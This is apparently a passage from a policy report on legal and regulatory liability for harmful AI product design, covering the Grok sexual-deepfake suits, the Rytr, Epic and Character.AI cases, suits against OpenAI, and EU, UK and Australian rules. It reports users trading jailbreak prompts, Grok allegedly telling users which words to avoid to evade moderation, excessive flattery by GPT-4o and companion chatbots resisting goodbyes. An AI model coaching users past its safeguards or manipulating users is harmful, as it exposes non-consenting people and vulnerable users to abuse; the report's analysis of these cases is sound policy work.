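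How much a company should give up also depends on what else people use the feature for. A preset that undresses people in photos has almost no legitimate use, so a company loses little by removing it, even if some users find another tool. An edit button has many harmless uses, so a company could keep it for users' own pictures, require consent for edits to other people's, and show a warning when the filter's result is uncertain.

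## United States law: deception, unfair practices and defective design

A company that leaves a harmful feature in its product may have to defend that decision in court. The United States has no general federal law on the design of AI products, so state attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, have turned to consumer-protection laws that predate chatbots. "In the absence of federal action, AGs have stepped into the breach," Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, said in Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX Over Grok* (2026). People who believe a product injured them can also sue its maker, often under product liability law.

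### What each theory must prove

A deception case is about what a company told people or failed to tell them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, treats a claim or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their decisions. The agency doesn't have to show that the company meant to mislead anyone. State laws use similar tests but differ in detail.

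An unfairness case can succeed even if the company told the truth. Under federal law, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

In a defective-design case, the injured person must show that the design made the product unreasonably dangerous and that the defect caused the injury. Many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Others ask whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect.

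| Theory | What the person suing must show | Example from an imagined photo editor |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | A misleading claim or omission that matters to consumers | The company says the editor blocks sexual edits of real people, but it often makes them |
| Unfairness | Substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh | A one-tap preset undresses people in photos and has almost no legitimate use |
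| Defective design | An unreasonably dangerous design that caused this person's injury | A consent check would have stopped the edit that humiliated her |

Deception is usually easier to prove than unfairness or defective design, because a court can compare the company's words with the product's behaviour. But the company could correct its words without changing the design. Unfairness and defective design claims apply to the design itself, so a court has to weigh its benefits or compare it with a safer version.

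Consumer-protection law has some of the same difficulty with third parties as the dark-pattern catalogues. A student in a faked nude, for example, may never have been a customer of the company that made the tool. The states suing over Grok can partly avoid this problem because many of the people in the edited photos had accounts on X. Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026) describes Virginia's suit as seeking justice for the "millions of Virginians who maintain accounts on X", which leaves out victims who have never used the site.

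### Epic Games and an unsafe default

The FTC had already treated a default setting as an unfair practice in its case against Epic Games, the maker of the video game Fortnite, which settled in December 2022. Fortnite turned on live voice and text chat by default and matched children and teenagers with strangers. The FTC alleged that other players had bullied, threatened and sexually harassed children through the chat, and that Epic's staff had urged the company to make it opt-in. Epic eventually added a way to turn voice chat off, but the FTC said users had trouble finding it.

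The FTC's case against Epic fits the three conditions for unfairness well. The alleged injury was serious, a child could hardly avoid a risk that nobody had explained, and players who wanted chat could still have turned it on if it had been off by default. Other players did the harassing, but the FTC held Epic responsible for the setting that exposed children to them.

Epic agreed to keep chat off for children and teenagers unless they, or a parent for younger children, turned it on. It also paid a $275 million penalty, but for violating a children's privacy rule, not for having chat on by default. In a separate settlement over dark patterns, Epic agreed to pay $245 million in refunds. The FTC alleged that confusing buttons had led players to buy things with a single press, for example while trying to wake the game from sleep mode.

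Epic settled, so no judge decided whether an unsafe default is unfair. The settlement shows what the FTC was willing to allege and what a large company would accept, but it is weaker authority than a ruling. The children were also Epic's own users, so the case is less useful as a guide to harms against people who do not use the product and have no chat setting to change, such as someone whose photo a stranger edits.

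### Virginia and Oregon against the makers of Grok

On 23 November 2026 Virginia and Oregon became the first states to sue over Grok's sexualised images. Baltimore had brought a case under its own consumer-protection ordinance in March, according to City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026). Both states sued X, the renamed xAI companies and SpaceX, which had acquired xAI in February. SpaceX had told investors in October that Virginia was considering a suit, according to Stanciuc's *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (2026). As of 2 December, the allegations in both cases were unresolved.

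Virginia alleges that the companies removed safeguards that were standard in the industry and marketed a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) describes the other choices that Virginia names. In their published system prompt, the companies told Grok to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean that someone was under age. Users openly traded "jailbreak" prompts, which get around a model's safeguards, and Virginia alleges that the companies didn't promptly deal with them. Virginia also describes how X put the editing tools inside the social network, so that a user could start with someone's post and share the result on the same site.

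Virginia alleges in its complaint that the companies made these choices because they saw "a market opportunity for more profits" (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*). Virginia also alleges that limiting image tools to subscribers didn't stop the abuse but "simply made that generation profitable".

Most of these allegations are about design, but Virginia's legal claims are about deception. The state accuses the companies of misrepresenting which safeguards they had and how well they enforced them, and of intentionally concealing risks. The design choices help its case mainly as evidence that the companies' assurances were false. In January, for instance, X announced changes to stop Grok from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Virginia calls X's statements about those changes false or misleading because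 people could still make such images through Grok's separate app and website.

Some independent reporting supports that claim. Reporters at The Verge got sexualised edits through other routes in January, and Reuters found in February that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when users warned that the subjects hadn't consented. Virginia's investigators say that Grok's moderation was inconsistent and that the chatbot told users which words to avoid. If a court accepts this last allegation, the companies will find it harder to blame users for getting around the safeguards.

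Oregon's case goes further. It accuses the companies of "unconscionable" practices as well as misrepresentation and failure to disclose known risks (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). According to Popular AI, Oregon argues that offering Grok with inadequate safeguards was unlawful in itself. The table compares the two cases.

| | Virginia | Oregon |
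|---|---|---|
| What the companies said | Misrepresented the safeguards and their enforcement | Gave misleading assurances about safety |
| What they didn't say | Intentionally concealed risks | Failed to disclose known, significant defects |
| The design itself | No separate claim | Offering the tool without adequate safeguards was unconscionable |
| Maximum penalty per wilful violation | $2,500 | $25,000 |
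| Other remedies | Court order, restitution to consumers and return of gains | Permanent court order and return of gains |

Oregon's extra claim would matter if the companies had made no promises, or had truthfully warned everyone that Grok could undress people in photos. But it is harder to win. The Oregon statute's examples of unconscionable tactics, such as knowingly taking advantage of a customer's ignorance, mostly involve a seller mistreating the buyer. The list isn't exhaustive, but a court would have to extend it to cover a product that some customers used to mistreat other people.

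The size of a penalty depends on what a court counts as one violation. Suppose a company made 20 misleading statements and 100,000 people in each state saw them. If each statement is one violation, the most the company could owe is $50,000 in Virginia and $500,000 in Oregon. If each person misled is one violation, the maximum rises to $250 million in Virginia and $2.5 billion in Oregon. Oregon has asked the court to count each misrepresentation, omission or unconscionable tactic as a separate violation.

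A court order could change the product more than a fine would. In January, 35 attorneys general signed a letter asking for several changes to Grok. One, listed by the Washington State Attorney General's Office, was to let X users control whether Grok could edit their content. As with Sora's likeness settings, the effect would depend largely on whether X allowed editing by default.

### "Bad actors" and suits against users

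The company replied that "bad actors" had misused the tool. It says they deliberately broke its terms of service and worked to get around its safeguards. It also says that it promptly tightened those safeguards, and that it acts against accounts and reports offenders to the police. It wants the people who make such material prosecuted "to the fullest extent of the law".

xAI had already sued one of its users. In July 2026 it brought a case against a man who, it alleges, used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, as Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, reports. By late November the company was suing at least two people in the United States over child sexual abuse material. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) points out in its title that xAI was facing lawsuits over the same problem.

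A user who makes an abusive image is responsible for it, but a company can also be responsible for a design that made the abuse easy. Suing users may deter a few determined offenders but is unlikely to reach most casual ones. Fontana and colleagues found hundreds of people misusing Grok in only a sample of its public conversations, and a company can't sue people on that scale.

### Rytr and tools that make misuse easy

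The FTC has taken both sides of this dispute in the case of Rytr, a small AI writing service. Rytr offered templates for different kinds of text, including one for testimonials and reviews. A user could enter a few words, choose a tone and get as many reviews as they liked.

In September 2024 the FTC alleged that these reviews contained specific details unrelated to what the user had typed. A request for a review of a dog shampoo could produce praise for its effect on the dog's coat, which the user had not mentioned. Some subscribers had generated hundreds of reviews, and a few tens of thousands.

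The FTC claimed that Rytr had given its users the means to deceive others, and that offering its review-generating feature was unfair because it was likely to flood the market with fake reviews. Rytr settled without admitting wrongdoing. The final order of December 2024 banned the company from selling any service dedicated to generating reviews or promoted for that purpose.

The commissioners had split three to two. The dissenters, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, argued that a tool isn't unlawful merely because somebody could use it to deceive. They objected that the FTC had not shown that customers posted false reviews. The tool also had honest uses, such as helping a buyer write a real opinion of a product.

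Ferguson later became the FTC's chairman, and in December 2025 the agency set the order aside. It concluded that the original complaint had not met the legal requirements for either claim and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. It acted under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which required the agency to review earlier orders of this kind.

The reversal is right about one weakness in the evidence. The FTC counted the reviews people had generated, but the harm happens when customers read them. Nobody knew what share of the reviews users had posted, or what share of those were false. Tens of thousands of reviews from one account are strong evidence of false reviews, since few people have that many honest opinions about products, but that evidence is still circumstantial.

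But the dissenters' argument fits a blank text box, which people can use to write a fake review or anything else, better than it fits Rytr's template. The template required almost no information and supplied the rest, so even an honest customer would have had to remove invented details. A narrower order could have let Rytr keep the template if it used only facts the user had entered. That would have preserved most of the honest use and made fake reviews harder to produce in bulk.

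The decision doesn't bind the states, which enforce their own laws, and no court reviewed it. But it suggests that the current FTC is unlikely to bring a case like Oregon's, which treats offering a poorly safeguarded tool as the violation. The objection applies less to Virginia's approach because that approach concerns what the companies said.

### Character.AI and product liability

Most of the people harmed in the Grok and Rytr cases did not use the tools themselves. Product liability has so far been more important in cases about harm to users. The best-known of these concerned Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October.

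Garcia alleged that Character.AI was defective because, among other things, it presented chatbots as human, did not properly check users' ages and did not let users filter out indecent content. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Character.AI was a service rather than a product and that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered the chatbots' words.

In May 2025 the federal judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead, including those for defective design. Product liability traditionally doesn't cover ideas, so a reader usually can't sue a publisher over harmful advice in a book. But Conway distinguished the app from the ideas in its conversations, and held that Character.AI was a product as far as Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app. She reasoned that conversations may have harmed Setzer, but the alleged defects had made those conversations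 possible.

The distinction is useful for cases about interfaces. Age checks, filters and default settings are clearly parts of the app. A model's tendency to flatter is harder to classify, because it results from design choices but appears only in the text the model produces.

The ruling established only that Garcia could try to prove her case, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a lawsuit assumes that its factual allegations are true. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the design was defective or had caused a death. Character.AI had already stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025.

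Character.AI has since entered bankruptcy, and 40 attorneys general have filed in the case. Bankruptcy pauses most private lawsuits against a company, including those over product design, but states can generally continue to enforce consumer-protection laws. A state can still obtain an order against a harmful practice, but it can't collect a penalty outside the bankruptcy process. Injured users with unpaid claims usually have to share whatever is left with other creditors.

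A bankrupt chatbot company can also sell its assets, which could include its models, characters and records of intimate conversations. Buyers often acquire such assets free of old claims. A new owner might not have to keep the safer design unless the terms of sale or a separate order require it.

### The suits against OpenAI

State officials have made similar complaints about ChatGPT, a much larger product. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight states filed coordinated suits on 14 October. Oregon followed on 17 November, six days before it sued over Grok. In *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*, the Arizona Attorney General's Office presents its case as one about deception over ChatGPT's safety.

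In the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about ChatGPT's safety and failed to fix a product it knew was harming children. Oregon's main complaint about design is that ChatGPT offers a "human-like experience" that draws children into emotional dependence. It also alleges that ChatGPT has given children instructions for suicide.

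Oregon is seeking $2.035 billion. If the whole sum were penalties at the state's maximum of $25,000 per wilful violation, it would represent 81,400 violations. As with Grok, how much the state could recover would depend heavily on how a court counted violations.

The research supports some of Oregon's allegations better than others. Tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate showed that ChatGPT could give dangerous answers about self-harm and eating disorders. The claim that human-like design causes dependence is less well established. The trial by Fang and colleagues found that an engaging voice had no significant effect, although it didn't study children in crisis. Oregon could win its deception claim without settling this question if it showed that OpenAI described ChatGPT as safer for children than the company had reason to believe.

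OpenAI explained how it defends ChatGPT's design in an earlier private case, which the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, brought that August. They alleged that features of GPT-4o, including its memory, human-like expressions of empathy and tendency to agree, had made their son dependent on it. OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 update to this model because it flattered users excessively.

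In its November 2025 reply, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It said that Raine had misused the product by getting around its safeguards, that its terms required users under 18 to have a parent's permission, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Those referrals are relevant evidence about the product's guardrails, but they also mean that the conversations continued after more than 100 signs of danger. The parents argue, in part, that a safer design would have ended the conversations.

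### The FTC's inquiry into companion chatbots

The FTC has been less active against chatbots than the states have been, but in September 2025 it opened an inquiry into chatbots that act as companions. It ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they test for harm to children before and after release.

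Companies have to answer such orders, but the inquiry is a study, not an accusation of lawbreaking. The FTC doesn't appear to have published any findings from it. The FTC used the same power for an earlier study of social media and video companies, which ran from December 2020 to September 2024.

Companies' answers to the FTC could fill a large gap in the evidence. If a company has compared two versions of an AI companion and recorded both return visits and signs of distress, the FTC can ask for the results. It could then publish combined figures without revealing trade secrets. Companies that never measured distress would have little to hand over, but it would be useful to know that they hadn't measured it.

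### How courts have received the defences

A company can argue that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words, or an image a user asks for, as speech. This argument is weak against a deception claim, because the Constitution does not protect misleading commercial statements. It is stronger against a claim that would make a company change what its model produces. In Garcia's case, Judge Conway accepted that Character.AI could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but said she was not ready, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

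Musk's company has also challenged a Minnesota law against nudification tools. On 4 September 2026, federal judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law, although the US Justice Department had supported the company (Raw Story, *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law*, 2026). The challenge continues, and that ruling does not settle whether the law is constitutional. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) argues that the law is too broad. A rule against sexual edits of real people without their consent would be easier to defend than one that also covered satire or imaginary adults.

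Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally protects websites from liability for material that someone else provides. It would help X most against a complaint that X hosted an image made with another company's tool. It would help less with an image that Grok generated, because the protection doesn't extend to content that a company helped create. Character.AI did not rely on Section 230 when it asked Conway to dismiss Garcia's case.

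Courts have also let some design claims proceed even when users provided the content. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the parents of young men who had died in a high-speed car crash sued the maker of Snapchat. They alleged that the app's filter for displaying a user's speed on a photo or video encouraged reckless driving. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not bar the case, because it concerned Snap's duty to design a reasonably safe product rather than anything a user had posted. The case is unusually close to those about features that encourage misuse, because the filter did not force anyone to speed.

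Two later rulings may matter more to Virginia. The Richmond court that will hear the Grok case has already let the state sue TikTok under the same consumer-protection act, though it did not decide whether TikTok had broken the law. *Richmond City Circuit Court Rejects TikTok's Request to Dismiss Case*, from the Virginia Attorney General's Office, reports that neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment barred the claims. According to the same office, a federal court rejected Meta's request to decide a group of states' claims without a trial. The states allege that Meta designed features to addict young people and misled the public about the risks. The court agreed with Virginia that Meta had not obtained parents' consent in the way a children's privacy law requires, but it left the claims about harmful features for trial.

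A company that blames the user can use its terms of service to help show that it prohibited what the user did. But product designers are generally expected to plan for foreseeable misuse, and after January 2026 xAI could hardly claim not to have foreseen people using Grok to undress others in photos. This defence is also weaker when the victim is not the user. A court may reduce an injured user's damages if the user was partly to blame, but a woman whose photo a stranger edits has not misused the product.

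xAI has tried to use its terms against a victim too. The writer Ashley St. Clair sued it in January 2026, alleging that Grok had continued to produce sexual fakes of her after she had told it publicly that she didn't consent. KTVZ reports that xAI sued her in turn for $75,000, arguing that its terms required her to bring any dispute in a particular Texas county.

In a separate privacy case, a federal judge in California found that Grok's sign-up and chat screens didn't give reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms, so xAI could not use those terms to move the case to Texas (Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*). The ruling concerned where the case should be heard, but a company that blames users for breaking its rules may also have to show that its screens made those rules visible.

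**Causation.** A state that sues a company for deception can obtain a penalty by showing that the company made misleading claims, and it usually doesn't have to prove that the product's design increased misuse. A person who sues over a defective design has to prove that the design caused their own injury, and the company can argue that the user would have found another tool.

In the earlier hypothetical, people used the edit button to make 500 harmful images, 100 of which would have appeared even with the old text box. If the people who made the other 400 would not have used another tool instead, the button was necessary for 80% of the images. A victim could then argue that hers was more likely than not one of them, which is the usual standard in a civil case. If 300 of those 400 images would have appeared through other tools, the figure falls to 20%, and she would need evidence about the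 particular person who made hers. A message showing that he had never thought of doing it until he saw the button would help her a great deal.

Victims rarely have such evidence when they sue, but they can demand a company's internal records if the case continues. In a proposed class action by women over sexual fakes made with Grok, a federal judge declined to pause the case or transfer it to Texas (Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). If the women's lawyers obtain X's logs from December 2025, they could compare website and app users, as described earlier, and estimate how many harmful edits the visible button added.

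## European, British and Australian law: duties to assess and change a design

The American cases are mostly about harm that has already happened. European and British law also requires large platforms, before they launch a new feature, to work out how it could cause harm and to reduce the risk. If a platform skips this work or does it badly, a regulator can fine it without proving that the feature injured a particular person.

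A victim who sues over the hypothetical edit button has to show that her image probably wouldn't have existed without it. A regulator can start by checking the company's files to see whether anyone estimated, before launch, how often people would use the button on photos of strangers. But the company assesses itself, and it has a commercial reason to conclude that the feature is safe.

Regulators can also demand changes to a feature. In February 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, said in preliminary findings that TikTok's endless feed could put users into "autopilot mode" and that the company should change the app's design. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and can contest them before the Commission decides. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, reports that the fine could reach 6% of the worldwide turnover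 of TikTok's parent company. The parent company had reportedly hoped to take in up to $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion.

### The EU's ban on manipulative interfaces

The Commission was acting under the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online services. Article 25, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, bans online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly under this article, because X's blue tick suggested that X had verified an account, when anyone could buy the tick. X then had 60 working days to say how it would end the deception, according to SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. The Commission accepted corrective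 measures from X in July 2026 (Boursorama, *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025*, 2026).

Article 25 has the same gap as the dark-pattern catalogues, because it protects only the user's own decisions. It also applies only to platforms, which distribute users' content to the public, so it may not cover a chatbot that people use in private.

Article 25 also doesn't apply to practices "covered by" EU consumer or data-protection law, and lawyers disagree about what that means. Article 25 adds little if consumer law covers everything a company does to sell to consumers, but it can apply to some of those practices if consumer law covers only what it forbids. Consumer law is mainly about decisions such as whether to buy something, and the law firm Osborne Clarke says that merely urging users to stay online longer doesn't directly count. A private companion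 app that makes people feel guilty about leaving might therefore fall outside both laws.

### Whether X had to assess Grok before launch

The Act's duties on risk fit the Grok episode better, because they cover harm to anyone. They apply to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU, including X. Article 34 of the Act (*Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2022) requires these companies to assess risks from the design, functioning and use of their services every year, and also before "deploying functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks, for example by changing a feature or an interface. PPC Land's *Systemic risk* explains that these articles concern whether a service's parts combine to spread illegal posts widely, while a single illegal post is a matter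 for moderators.

There is a good argument that X had to assess the edit button before launch. The button put an image-editing model next to other people's photos, and seven months earlier reporters had described Grok undressing women in replies. X could answer that its app already had the same function in a menu, so the button alone changed little. A company that adds a feature in small steps can make that argument about each step, even if the steps together greatly change the risk.

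The yearly duty doesn't depend on how important any single change was. Yet Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk. In one report, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that each of Grok's three variants is either part of X or a related system, although X might say that Grok is a separate service. Vergnolle's conclusion is one scholar's reading that no court has tested, but it is hard to see how a chatbot that posts from its own account on X could be unrelated to X.

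The European Commission opened an investigation into X on 26 January 2026. According to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), it is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's features and sent the Commission a risk report before deploying them. The Commission said the risks "seem to have materialised". On 3 December, Vergnolle still treated the outcome as open.

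Ten months is not unusually long for such a case. The European Commission began investigating Meta in April 2024 and reached preliminary findings about scam advertisements on 3 December 2026. Its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists changes Meta could make, including verifying advertisers and making scams easier to report. The Grok surge that the Times measured took only nine days, far less time than either case. A duty to assess risks in advance prevents little harm if companies expect regulators to raise a missing assessment only years later.

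Data-protection law also applies to product design. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* describes an Irish inquiry into whether X built data protection into Grok's design and default settings and whether it assessed the impact on people's data. This law protects anyone whose personal data a company uses, including a woman who has never had an account on X but appears in a photo there. It also deals directly with defaults, such as X's setting that opened every photo to editing.

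### The AI Act and the ban on nudification tools

The EU's AI Act applies to AI systems whether or not they belong to a platform. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. It also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social and economic situation. The disability-services network EPR notes that the second ban covers harm to another person. So these bans can protect third parties, but only when the system manipulates or exploits somebody. An edit button whose user knows exactly what it does would probably be lawful under both.

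Companion chatbots that resist a goodbye come closer to breaching the ban on manipulation. However, the replies that De Freitas and colleagues tested delayed people by about 80 seconds, which is hardly significant harm. A regulator would need evidence of the effects of such replies over months, or on people in crisis. The European Commission's guidelines give examples of banned practices but aren't binding.

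A more specific ban began to apply on 2 December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*, explains that it covers AI systems that produce realistic pictures, video or audio depicting the intimate parts or sexual activity of an identifiable person, unless that person has explicitly consented. A separate clause covers child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The consent must come from the person shown, so a box that the user ticks shouldn't be enough.

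The EU ban on AI nudification affects general image editors as well as tools built to undress people. Providers may not put an AI system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against nudified images, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection, according to Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*. A company can therefore break the law by leaving out safeguards, even if it never meant its editor to undress anyone.

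Much depends on what "adequate" means. In the earlier hypothetical, the photo editor refused a larger share of harmful requests after the button was added but still produced more harmful images. If regulators look only at the refusal rate, they could approve the more harmful product. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027 (Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026)), so it can still take the interface into account.

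The wording Faisal reports also seems not to cover many of the pictures that caused the outcry over Grok, because an edit that puts a woman in a bikini may humiliate her without showing her intimate parts or any sexual activity.

Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU just after the ban began, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). A day or so is too short to judge a law, but these sites clearly hadn't left in anticipation of it. *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (Benton, 2026) reports that the Commission has also asked Apple, Google and Meta how they stop such apps from spreading on their services. Those companies can block some of the easiest ways to find an app even when its maker ignores the law.

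### Britain's Online Safety Act and the investigation of X

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires services to assess the risk of illegal content, including the risk from their "functionalities", the features through which users interact, such as posting, sharing and messaging. The law firm Katten explains that a service must update its assessment before making any significant change. "Significant" is a lower threshold than the EU's "critical impact", so X would find it harder to argue that the edit button was too minor to assess.

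Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026. It sent X legally binding demands for information, and in February and March its researchers tested X and Grok with their own accounts and devices (Digital Policy Alert (2026)). Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order internet providers to block a site.

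The results so far are modest. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, reports that accounts that had not proved their age could still see some pornography behind X's age checks. X fixed this, and Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content. The fix is the only design change Ofcom reports from the investigation, and Ofcom says the flaw was not directly related to the complaints about Grok. By then Ofcom had not issued a provisional notice, the step before a final decision, and it promised another update by the end of the year.

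The Act also covers only some of the ways to reach Grok. Ofcom (2026) said in February that it could not investigate how the stand-alone Grok service creates illegal images. The Act doesn't cover a chatbot at all if users can't share its output with one another on the service, it doesn't search the internet and it can't produce pornography. Ofcom therefore has much less power over Grok's own app than over Grok's public replies on X. A user of the app still commits a crime by creating such an image or asking for one, which became illegal on 6 February.

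### Australia's codes and its action against nudification sites

Australia has rules that specifically cover companion chatbots. In September 2025 its online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, registered industry codes that took effect for these products in March 2026. Services that can produce sexual material, or content encouraging suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, must keep children away from it, in many cases by checking users' ages. The regulator also ordered four companies, including the makers of Character.AI and Chai, to explain how they protected children.

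An age check limits who can use a feature without changing the feature itself. A companion app could therefore comply with the codes and still make adults feel guilty when they say goodbye.

The regulator has used its existing powers against nudification tools. It formally warned a British company whose sites had about 100,000 Australian visitors a month, and criticised it for marketing features that included a "sex mode". In November 2025 the company withdrew three of the sites from Australia. Blocking a country stops casual visitors, but people elsewhere and Australians who disguise their location still get the same product.

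### New rules or better enforcement

Vergnolle doubts that Europe needs more law when the Commission has yet to enforce existing law, and notes that the US government is pressing the Commission to do less. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh, of the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, also calls for firmer action. In June 2025 AlgorithmWatch used the Digital Services Act to ask X for data on accounts that promote nudification tools, but X refused, while Apple and Google made data from their app stores fairly easy to obtain.

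Others want the proposed Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law that would deal with dark patterns and addictive design. It was still in preparation in May 2026, when the DSA Observatory (2026), a research project on the Digital Services Act, called for an ambitious version. The project argued that existing law deals with particular manipulated choices but misses how companies build whole services around engagement. A 2025 investigation by the Dutch group Bits of Freedom found manipulative designs on six large platforms despite the existing bans (EDRi's *New research shows online platforms use manipulative design to influence users* (2025)). Both sides could cite this finding, since it could mean either that the rules are too weak or that nobody is enforcing them.

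Which side has the better case depends on the product.

| Where someone makes a sexual fake | EU risk duties | EU nudification ban | Britain's Online Safety Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok on X | Apply | Applies if safeguards are inadequate | Applies to images that users share |
| Grok's own app | Apply if it is a "related system" of X | Applies if safeguards are inadequate | Doesn't cover privately made images unless they are pornographic |
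| A small nudification site | Don't apply | Applies | Requires age checks if it offers pornography |

The EU already had suitable rules for Grok on X, and enforcing them sooner would probably have achieved more than a new ban. The ban does fill a gap for small nudification sites. The Digital Fairness Act would be most useful for companion apps. It might do little for people in faked images, because the Commission's consultation described dark patterns as designs that influence consumers' own decisions, according to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked*.

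Companies object that duties about design are too vague to follow. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* describes the Act's list of risks as broad and ambiguous, and heise online's *AI Act in practice* reports that undefined terms in the AI Act left companies unsure what was allowed. A company that can't tell what a regulator will accept may drop a useful feature or spend heavily on lawyers. But precise rules are easier to get around. After X blocked bikini edits, Grok still put women in leotards, and a law listing forbidden garments would have left a similar gap. Publishing examples of acceptable and unacceptable designs would help more than trying to list every harmful feature.

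A duty to assess first can also delay features that most people would use harmlessly. The delay needn't have been long for X's edit button, because the company had already seen for months how people used the same function in its app. A new feature is harder to assess, since the best evidence may come from a small trial, and a strict reading of the EU rule would require an assessment even before the trial. But a trial limited to 1% of users would be unlikely to have a "critical impact", so Article 34 probably allows one without a prior assessment.

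## Whether safety evaluations should cover the interface

To estimate how often people will misuse a new edit button, a company has to observe people using it. The usual safety evaluation can't help much, because it tests the model without the button.

### What a model evaluation holds fixed

Evaluators usually send a fixed set of prompts directly to the model and have a person or another model judge each output. Reusing the prompts lets them compare a new model with an old one, but the scores measure only how often the model complies with harmful requests, not how often people make them.

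AI companies publish many of these results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the main tests of harmful requests use conversations that resemble difficult cases from real use. OpenAI ran the tests without the filters and other safeguards in its products, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. The results show that Astra handles hard cases at least as safely as its predecessor, but they don't measure how often ChatGPT users receive harmful answers.

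Some tests use conditions closer to those in the product. OpenAI tested Astra's replies to users under 18 with that age group's protections switched on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that the model answered single harmful requests badly somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It did better on the consumer website claude.ai, where Anthropic adds safety instructions to the system prompt. Anthropic reported a similar benefit for Claude Opus 5.

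Anthropic found that some replies about suicide and self-harm had become worse with the earlier models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It largely dealt with the problem by changing claude.ai's system prompt. A business that builds its own chatbot on one of these models doesn't automatically get those instructions, so its customers could still receive the worse replies.

These tests compare what the model writes under different instructions. They don't measure whether a new button, preset or notification would lead more people to make harmful requests. Anthropic ran into a related limit when it tested whether Mythos 5.1 could run an influence campaign. It called the result inconclusive, partly because the test used simulated targets instead of people.

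### Three layers of evaluation

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) proposes adding two layers to the usual tests of capability, which cover what a system can produce. The human interaction layer covers what happens when particular people use the system for particular purposes, and the systemic impact layer covers effects on society, the economy and the environment.

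The paper uses misinformation as its example. A capability test can show how often a model makes false statements. Whether people believe them depends partly on the product, such as whether it clearly labels AI-made content, so researchers have to study users. Any effect on public trust in the media would appear only at the third layer.

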